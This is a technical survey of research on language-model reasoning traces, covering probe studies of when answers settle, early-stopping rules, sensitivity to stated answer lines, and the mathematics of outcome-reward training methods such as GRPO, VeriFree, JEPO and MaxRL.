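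They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers summarised this pattern by comparing how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy, where a difference of 0 means they gained it at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

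When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although a probe had given its eventual answer more than 90% probability since the first step. How early a probe can predict the answer depends partly on the model's size. On MMLU-Redux, a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the trace, but for a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

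The gap between probe and reader shows that someone reading the text would learn the answer later than someone probing the network. It isn't proof of pretence, because the researchers told the reader to name no option if the text so far was insufficient. The reader would therefore lag behind the probe on any trace that discusses all the options before choosing one.

Expressions of doubt were more informative than the word "performative" suggests. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 instances of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. It was less clear whether reconsiderations came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. They tended to come after for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and before for gpt-oss-120b, and the pattern changed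 with the number of steps the researchers allowed between the two events.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that difficulty determines how much of a trace is performative, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the task. They probably disagree largely because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed most of the easy questions and therefore much of the variation in difficulty.

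### Stopping once the answer has settled

If the answer settles early, a program could stop the trace there and save the remaining tokens. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. However, this share can only be measured once the trace is complete, because a program can't tell while the model is still writing whether it will keep its current answer.

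Stopping a trace as soon as a probe is confident can return a wrong answer. *Reasoning Theater* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. The trace first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching option, which was wrong, reached 90%. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to "none of the above".

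Min and colleagues compared several stopping rules. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

| When the program stops the trace | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 81.7% |
| When consecutive trial answers agree | 90.9% | 23.2% |
| When a trial answer is confident enough | 22.4% | 81.3% |
| When the reasoning repeats itself and the trial answer is confident and stable | 28.2% | 82.5% |

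Stopping based only on agreement between trial answers saved more than 90% of the tokens on both AIME sets, but it got every problem wrong. A model can evidently give the same wrong answer several times in a row when it is forced to answer before it has done the calculation.

The last rule in the table is the researchers' own. A small model compares each step with the one before it, and the program prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer only when the two steps are close in meaning. It stops the reasoning if the answer has high confidence and comes up again, with similar confidence, at the next repetitive step. Across the five models, this reduced token use by 26.2% on average with no loss of accuracy. The gain of 0.8 points in the table is too small to mean much, since each AIME set has only 30 problems. Trial answers also use tokens. With one 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond,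 the rule based on confidence alone used about four times as many tokens as letting the model finish.

Reading the network's internal values avoids most of that computation. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when a model had reached its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping with the same probe saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA Diamond, though their abstract gives savings of 80% and 30%. Their program returns the probe's prediction as the answer, so it works only when the possible answers form a short, fixed list.

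### What a model takes from a finished trace

Researchers have often tried to identify which steps matter by corrupting some of them and measuring how much accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, May 2026) found a serious flaw in this method. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the end of a solution also corrupts the stated answer.

Garcia gave models GSM8K questions with worked solutions and asked for the answer. With the solution intact, Qwen2.5-3B was right 97% of the time. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution made almost no difference, but errors in the last third cut accuracy to 21%. Most of that drop depended on the line that stated the answer. When Garcia removed that line and left the reasoning as it was, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

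Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affected the model's answer far more than the steps did, but the model could use the steps when it had to. On a related set of questions, it was right 58% of the time with correct steps and no answer line, compared with 6% with the question alone. When a wrong answer line followed the steps, the model usually copied it. It followed the wrong answer 69% of the time for solutions it had written itself and 63% of the time for solutions from the benchmark.

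When given correct steps and a wrong last line, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, followed the wrong answer only 1% of the time and was right 94% of the time. Garcia reports rates of up to 100% for models with 7 billion parameters, but the wording of the wrong line varied between tests. A fairer comparison is Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the wrong answer 59% of the time with the same wording as the 32-billion-parameter model. Size isn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed it 98% of the time with that wording.

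The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the last line to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. These models apparently give special weight to an answer that comes just before they write their own.

These experiments measure how a model reads a completed solution rather than how it produces one. They still affect how to interpret the corruption test at the commitment boundary, because a trace cut there may end with a statement of the answer. Removing every statement of the answer before running the test would better test whether the earlier steps matter.

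### Deciding early and computing step by step

One view is that models decide on an answer early in the trace and then explain it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

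Garcia found almost the opposite. Qwen2.5-3B answered 1.5% of GSM8K questions correctly when stopped before its first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the whole solution. After the first step, it could answer only 3.5% of the questions it eventually got right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 4.1%.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. These models can rarely produce GSM8K's numerical answers without working them out, so they had no answer to settle on early. The 32% is an average over four kinds of task, including choosing a software tool from a list, where the answer almost never changed, and four-option multiple choice, where it never changed on about half of the questions. Some of those unchanging answers will be facts the model knew, and others may be guesses it kept. Unchanging answers may also be wrong, whereas Garcia counted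 only correct ones.

The studies also define "early" differently. Garcia asked whether the answer was available after the first step, Datta and colleagues looked for the last change of answer, and Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest jump in confidence. An answer that settles halfway through a trace would count as late by Garcia's definition, even though half of the trace is still to be written. How a study treats brief changes of answer also matters. Datta and colleagues found about three short-lived flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and their smoothing method ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences.

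Average accuracy can also rise gradually when each answer changes suddenly. Suppose a model solves four problems, and its forced answer becomes correct after step 1 on the first, step 2 on the second, step 3 on the third and step 4 on the fourth. Each trace contains a single jump from wrong to right, but average accuracy rises steadily from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. Garcia's rising averages therefore don't show that any answer formed gradually.

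*Reasoning Theater* provides the best evidence that both descriptions can be true, because it applies the same measures to the same model. DeepSeek-R1's answer was largely predictable from the start on recall questions but emerged during the trace on questions that needed several steps. In the cafeteria problem, a small model's forced answer would probably change to 9 when it wrote 3 + 6 = 9, while a large model might be able to answer 9 before writing anything. Both might then check the sum.

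### Traces without meaning

If a trace helps because its steps are informative, training a model on irrelevant steps should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step of the trace.

The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells to explore, each with the number of moves g from the start and an estimate h of the distance to the goal, and at each step it explores the cell with the lowest g + h. In a maze, h is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, so a cell at (3, 4) with the goal at (10, 9) has h = 7 + 5 = 12. If that cell is 7 moves from the start, the trace contains the line "create 3 4 c7 c12" when the algorithm adds it to the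 list, and a similar line starting with "close" when the algorithm has finished with it.

The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Those trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on types of maze that were not in the training data. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made the paths more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid. Trace length was also only weakly related to how much computation the maze required.

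This is strong evidence that a trace can help a model without describing how to solve the problem. But the evidence comes from small models trained on one task in one rigid format, and models first trained on ordinary text may use their traces differently.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (June 2026), Wang and Reid sampled many traces per question from 25 models and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model checked that the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. On MATH-500, the longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones for 13 independently trained reasoning models (95% interval from 1.0 points less to no difference), but 1.9 points more accurate for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (1.0 to 2.7).

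Longer traces look harmful if the plans are not matched, because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. But matching them also leaves out any longer trace in which the model gave up one plan and found a better one, which may be among the main benefits of reasoning at length.

The kind of extra text also made a difference. Checking a result was more common in longer traces that did better than their shorter partners than in those that did worse, for both the distilled models and the other reasoning models. Restating and elaborating were no more common. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded short solutions with fluent but irrelevant text. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded solutions, from 2.5 points lower to 4.9 points higher across six models. Fuller solutions of similar length raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points.

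The maze models benefited from irrelevant traces, but irrelevant text barely helped these models, probably because the two were trained differently. Wei and colleagues' rows of dots also did not help a model that had never trained with them, while the maze models learned from the beginning to produce a path after an irrelevant trace. A network may be able to learn to use almost any tokens as extra room for computation, but models that learned to reason in ordinary language seem to depend more on what the text contains.

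### Explanation or working memory

Levy and colleagues present a trace as working memory by comparing it to a whiteboard. Many people also read a trace as an explanation of why the model gave its answer.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue against reading traces as explanations. Because typical training doesn't score the trace, nothing guarantees that the steps are valid or that they lead to the answer. The maze experiments, by some of the same researchers, show that correct answers can follow invalid steps. Training also partly determines how readable a trace is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, and DeepSeek added further training to reduce this in R1. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that traces resembling human notes give users false confidence in the answer.

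The paper is especially critical of the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in one of its model's traces. A person who says "aha" has just changed their mind. According to the paper, the model has no such inner state to change, and the only difference at its next step is one more token in its input. That describes the mechanism correctly, but a single token can greatly change what the network computes next. Using probes, *Reasoning Theater* also found that realisations and reconsiderations were about twice as common in responses where the model wasn't confident throughout. So these words carry some information about the model's uncertainty, although many of gpt-oss-20b's expressions of doubt came after its answer had settled.

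The position paper objects only to treating traces as explanations for users. It accepts that intermediate tokens improve performance and suggests that they give the model a scaffold for fitting itself to the solutions.

There is good evidence that models use the steps as working memory when a problem requires calculation. Garcia's models could rarely answer without the steps, and changing numbers before the commitment boundary often changed gpt-oss-20b's answer. The maze models are an exception here too, because a trace unrelated to the maze can't hold partial results about the path. Those models must have computed the path some other way.

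The two readings also differ in what they imply about errors in the trace. If the trace is an explanation, an error is a reason to doubt the answer, but if it is working memory, the effect depends on whether the model uses the faulty step again. A wrong number that appears before the answer has settled may well carry through to the final answer, while the same mistake in a later recheck usually leaves the answer unchanged.

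## Training on the final answer: where the reward and the gradient go

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. But training on it changes the probability of every token in the output, including any mistakes in the reasoning.

### Policy, reward and policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the policy is the model. A reward is a number that scores a finished output, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward on a question is the pass rate, written here as p.

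The model's probabilities depend on its parameters, the numbers stored in the network. The gradient of p, written ∇p, lists how fast p would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in that direction. The difficulty is that p depends on random draws of tokens and on a checking program, so there is no direct way to differentiate it. The policy gradient avoids this problem. For now let z be a whole output and r(z) its reward, so that

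p = Σ p(z | x) r(z)

The reward of a given output doesn't depend on the parameters, and the gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

∇p = Σ p(z | x) r(z) ∇log p(z | x)

This is an average over outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling outputs, scoring them and averaging r(z) ∇log p(z | x).

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.75 for a correct output and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so the average of reward times gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which equals the slope of p at the current θ.

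Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each output's reward before multiplying by ∇log p(z | x). The difference is called the output's advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because ∇log p(z | x) averages to zero over all outputs. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct output in the example contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the contributions vary less between outputs.

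### RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is this procedure with a checker supplying the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* made RLVR widely known. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces RLVR's main components to earlier work on sampling many solutions, scoring them with an outside signal and making the successful ones more likely.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for RLVR. One round of training on a question goes as follows:

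1. The model writes a group of N outputs for the same question.
2. The extraction function f reads off each answer, and the checker gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The program raises the probability of every token in outputs with positive advantages and lowers it in outputs with negative ones.

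In the earlier example, the eight outputs answered 42, 42, 17, 17, 17, 9, 5 and 3, where 42 is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The three outputs that answered 17 get the same advantage as the one that answered 3, because all wrong answers get the same reward.

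GRPO also limits how far one batch of outputs can move the model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, write out this part of the objective. For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the output's advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct output stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token in a wrong output stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The ratio differs from token to token, but A is the same for the whole output.

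If the outputs in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a mixed group as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ, where p is the question's pass rate and N is the number of outputs. With eight outputs, this is about 90% for a pass rate of 0.25, but only 8% for a pass rate of 0.01.

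### Credit for individual tokens

Because all tokens in an output share one advantage, a mistaken step in a correct output gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. In the cafeteria problem, if an output starts with 23 + 20 = 43 but recovers and answers 9, GRPO raises the probability of the mistaken sum with the rest of the output. If another output correctly starts with 23 − 20 = 3 but then miscalculates 3 + 6 as 10, GRPO lowers the probability of its correct first step. Working out which tokens contributed to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

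Much of this misplaced credit cancels over many outputs. Let pₖ be the probability that the model will reach the correct answer, given the first k tokens it has written. Resampling from an unfinished trace estimates this probability. Before any division by the standard deviation, the kth token receives credit of pₖ − pₖ₋₁, averaged over all possible continuations. A token therefore gains credit on average only if it makes a correct answer more likely.

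For example, suppose the chance of success is 25% at some point in a trace. The model writes "Wait" with probability 0.2, after which it succeeds 65% of the time, or "So" with probability 0.8, after which it succeeds 15% of the time. The average credit is +0.40 for "Wait" and −0.10 for "So". But 35% of the outputs that contain "Wait" still end in a wrong answer, and each of these lowers the probability of "Wait". Training has to average out this noise using at most one bit of information from the reward per output. If the model writes 20,000 tokens per output, a group of eight outputs provides at most eight bits of information about 160,000 tokens.

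The same formula shows that outcome rewards can't correct some mistakes even with unlimited samples. If the model always recovers from a mistaken step, the step doesn't change the probability of a correct answer, so its average credit is zero, and training on the answer alone doesn't systematically discourage it. Process rewards are one attempt to address this by scoring the steps themselves.

### The reasoning term and the answer term

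From here on, z is the trace alone and a is the answer that follows it. Since p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) p(a | x, z), the logarithm splits into two parts, and so does the gradient:

∇p = average of r × [∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a | x, z)]

The first part, the reasoning term, changes which traces the model writes. The second, the answer term, changes which answer the model gives after a particular trace.

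The reasoning term usually contributes most of the gradient because it covers thousands of tokens, while the answer may take only a few. The answer term also shrinks as the answer becomes certain. For a single token with probability q, the gradient with respect to that token's own score is 1 − q, which is 0.4 when q is 0.6 but only 0.001 when q is 0.999. Once a trace has stated its result, the model nearly always copies it, so training has little effect on the copying and mainly changes the share of traces that arrive at the right result.

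### VeriFree

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) uses this split to train a model without a checker. In its method, VeriFree, the model writes only the trace. A program then appends the reference answer, a\*, and runs the network once over the text to compute p(a\* | x, z), the probability that the model would have given that answer. This probability is the reward for the trace.

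If a\* is the only string that counts as correct, the new reward has the same average as the old one. For a fixed trace, an ordinary checker returns 1 with probability p(a\* | x, z) and 0 otherwise, so its average is p(a\* | x, z). The pass rate is therefore

p = Σ p(z | x) p(a\* | x, z)

and its gradient is the average over traces of

p(a\* | x, z) × [∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a\* | x, z)]

VeriFree and RLVR then have the same objective and, on average, the same gradient, but VeriFree's estimate is less noisy because it uses the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer and scoring it. In the earlier cafeteria example, with its invented probabilities, one trace in ten broke off early, and these traces led to the correct answer, 9, 60% of the time. RLVR would give such a trace a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives it 0.6. Over all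 the traces, this reduces the variance of the reward from 0.182 to 0.158.

The reduction in variance comes entirely from the trace that broke off. When a trace completely determines its answer, the exact average is 1 or 0, so the variance stays the same. VeriFree should therefore reduce noise most for models whose answers remain uncertain after the trace. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the single-answer case, VeriFree's variance is never higher than the ordinary estimate's, which means the reduction can be zero.

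Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not been trained as assistants, on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with training that used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | With a verifier | VeriFree |
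|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The two methods differ by 1.3 points at most, far less than either gained from training. VeriFree also reached a given accuracy in fewer steps with the 8B model, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lower variance. That explanation is plausible, but the verifier-based rewards also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. VeriFree's clearest advantage is practical, since it doesn't need a second model in memory or time to generate answers during training.

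The trace has to end at a token boundary that stays the same whichever answer follows. Splitting the text after the complete opening answer tag made training unstable, because the tag's last character can merge with the characters after it into a different token, so Zhou and colleagues ended the trace just before that character.

### When several answer strings are correct

An RLVR checker can accept 1.6 when the reference answer is 8/5, but VeriFree bases the reward only on the probability of the exact string in the dataset. Suppose that after one trace the model writes "1.6" with probability 0.50 and "8/5" with probability 0.45. Its answer is right 95% of the time, but the trace gets a reward of 0.45. If after another trace the model writes "8/5" with probability 0.60 and a wrong answer otherwise, that trace gets a higher reward, 0.60, even though the model is right only 60% of the time.

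In principle, the reward could be the total probability of all equivalent strings. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of computation, because a program would have to list every string the checker accepts, which is often impossible. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version by collecting equivalent answers to a set of MATH training problems from another model's outputs. Training with the extra strings improved results slightly. Their main dataset included only answers of fewer than seven tokens, for which alternative wordings are less of a problem than for longer text.

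Long answers cause a further difficulty because the probability of an exact string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Nearly every trace then has a reward close to zero, and the gradient almost vanishes. The logarithm of that probability is about −10.5 and still changes noticeably when the trace improves, which is one reason to train on log-probabilities.

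### The trace as a hidden variable

Datasets usually contain questions and answers but no traces. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity like the trace a hidden or latent variable. The probability of the answer is a sum over every value it could take:

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

This sum is the marginal likelihood of the answer, which majority voting estimates when a model is in use. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) proposed averaging over traces during training as well, by maximising log p(a\* | x).

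To do so, they needed the posterior distribution over traces, which is the probability of each trace once we know that the answer was a\*:

p(z | x, a\*) = p(z | x) p(a\* | x, z) / p(a\* | x)

In the cafeteria example, the three traces had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and led to the correct answer, 9, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6. The total probability of 9 was 0.76. Given that the answer was 9, the probabilities of the traces become 0.7/0.76 ≈ 0.92, 0, and 0.06/0.76 ≈ 0.08. Each trace's posterior probability is proportional to how often the model would write that trace and then answer 9. It doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so a trace that reaches 9 by luck still has some posterior probability.

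The gradient of log p(a\* | x) is the average of ∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a\* | x, z) over traces z drawn from the posterior p(z | x, a\*). If we could sample from this posterior, ordinary supervised training on the samples would therefore maximise the likelihood.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* why sampling from this posterior is hard. A program can easily score a complete trace, but a model writes from left to right. To draw the first token from the posterior, it would need the probability that each choice leads to a\*. A simple alternative is to generate traces normally and discard those that end in another answer. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the pass rate, or 100 attempts when p is 0.01. Hu and colleagues instead trained a model to approximate the posterior directly.

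### Sampling from the posterior

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, spreads the attempts over all of training. It stores one trace for each question. Whenever the question comes up, the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. The program then trains the model on the stored trace if that trace's answer is correct. An improved version also trains the model to make new traces with wrong answers less likely.

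In 2023, Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, adjusting only a block of numbers placed before the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, TRICE's greedy accuracy averaged 72.8%. The average was 64.6% when they discarded failed traces without keeping a memory, and 62.0% with STaR, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces. On GSM8K, discarding failures without a memory scored 77.9% and TRICE scored 74.7%, so the memory evidently doesn't always help, although the paper's summary presents TRICE as the better method in general.

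The paper also describes a failed alternative, in which traces were proposed by a trained guide model that could see the correct answer. In some runs, the guide learned to write empty traces. In others, it wrote almost exactly what the ordinary model would have written, including the mistakes, and then added the correct answer at the end. The average divergence between the two models was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer, so seeing the answer had little effect on the guide's reasoning.

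Wen and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. In their method, CoVRL, the model writes about half of its training traces after seeing only the question and the other half after seeing the answer too. A penalty discourages the training distribution from drifting from what the model would write without the answer. After CoVRL training on non-mathematical questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.2% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 37.8% before training, 47.1% with VeriFree and 47.9% with the best of the other methods without a checker. An even split worked better than using either kind of trace 90% of the time.

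### A lower bound on the log-probability

JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, avoids the posterior altogether. The obstacle is that log p(a\* | x) is the logarithm of an average over traces, and a program can't estimate its gradient without bias from a few samples. An average of logarithms is easier. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

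log p(a\* | x) ≥ average over traces of log p(a\* | x, z)

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the left, so raising it raises the minimum value the left can take. Suppose a model writes two traces equally often, and they give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The left-hand side is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The right-hand side is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, which is about −1.20. The gap of 0.51 equals the divergence between the model's ordinary distribution over traces (0.5 and 0.5) and the posterior given the correct answer (0.9 and 0.1).

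Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by drawing several traces, averaging the answer's probability across them, and taking the logarithm of that average. In the example, the bound improves to −0.95 with two traces and −0.80 with four, and approaches −0.69 as the number of traces grows.

With one trace, the gradient again has two terms. The reasoning term uses log p(a\* | x, z) as the reward. The answer term is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, with a weight of 1 however bad the trace is. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. If a trace concludes there are 7 apples when the answer is 6, JEPO would still train the model to write 6 after it. VeriFree multiplies the answer term by the model's probability of writing 6 after that trace, which is close to zero.

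The objection is weaker for the version with several traces. The gradient of the logarithm of an average weights each trace by its share of the total probability, so the two traces in the example would get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Tang and colleagues also found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 on the answer term worked best for short-answer mathematics, since a larger weight encouraged the model to memorise answers. For long proofs, a weight near 1 worked better. They suggest that a trace for a proof is often only an outline, so the model still has a lot to learn about writing the answer.

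The JEPO experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH, the version with four traces roughly matched RLVR on the test problems, although RLVR was trained with the same checker that scored the test. A second dataset contained about 22,000 problems, and the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of them. On this dataset, RLVR improved slightly faster by the checker's score, but JEPO did better when a language-model judge reconsidered the answers the checker had rejected. On proofs, JEPO gave the reference proofs a higher probability than supervised training did. Nobody graded the proofs that the models wrote, so this isn't evidence that JEPO's proofs were more often valid.

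In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On mathematics with short answers, they all performed about as well as the ordinary binary reward or slightly better. On long answers, VeriFree and the binary reward failed because the probability of an exact match was too small. Only a plain log-probability reward worked in every setting.

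Even so, it was no better on long answers than supervised training without a trace. The traces became very short early in training and stayed that way, so the model was in effect learning to answer directly. Attempts to keep the traces long made the results worse. The traces also shrank at first on short-answer mathematics, but they recovered. These experiments support log-probability rewards as a usable training signal for long answers, but they don't show that reasoning helped the models write those answers.

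### From pass rate to likelihood

VeriFree and JEPO both need the probability of a particular answer string. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., February 2026) introduced MaxRL, which keeps the ordinary checker and changes what training maximises. Here p is again the probability that the model gives any answer the checker accepts, so equivalent strings all count towards it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of p over all questions, while MaxRL approximately raises the average of log p.

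For a single question, maximising p and maximising log p have the same best solution, since log p rises whenever p does. Across questions, the two objectives assign different weights, because ∇log p = ∇p / p. Phan and colleagues noted in 2023 that STaR in effect maximises p rather than log p, so difficult questions have little influence on training.

The standard series for the logarithm connects log p with pass@k:

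log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent outputs all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term of the series. As a check, the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p, so the series sums to [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] ∇p = ∇p / p.

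In practice, MaxRL differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in the number it divides by. Suppose K of N outputs are correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up ∇log p(z | x) over the correct outputs and divides by N, while MaxRL divides the same sum by K. If two of eight outputs are correct, each correct output gets a weight of 1/8 in ordinary reinforcement learning and 1/2 in MaxRL.

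Dividing by K gives the average gradient of the correct outputs, whose expected value is ∇log p when at least one output is correct. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected update is [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ∇log p, which is the series cut off after N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas usually they only make an estimate less noisy.

In MaxRL, an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by that average. The table compares this with GRPO's advantage for groups of eight outputs.

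| Correct outputs out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | MaxRL: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7.00 / −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1.00 |

Within each row, MaxRL's advantages are a constant positive multiple of GRPO's. For any one group, MaxRL therefore pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO, but more or less strongly. Like GRPO, it gives every token in an output the same credit. The methods differ in how much weight they give each question relative to the others.

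### How much weight hard questions get

The gradient of each objective has the form w(p) × ∇p, averaged over questions, and only the weight w differs. The weight is always 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO with very large groups, and 1/p for maximum likelihood. The last two rows of the table give the average weights for groups of 16, the size Tajwar and colleagues used for their largest models.

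| Objective | Pass rate 0.01 | Pass rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | about 10 | 2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | about 3.7 | about 1.9 |
| MaxRL, groups of 16 | about 14 | 2 |

These weights multiply ∇p, which is small on hard questions. In the one-parameter model, ∇p is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.25 at 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore moves the model about 25 times as far on the easier question as on the harder one. GRPO with very large groups moves it about five times as far on the easier question, while maximum likelihood moves it about twice as far on the harder one.

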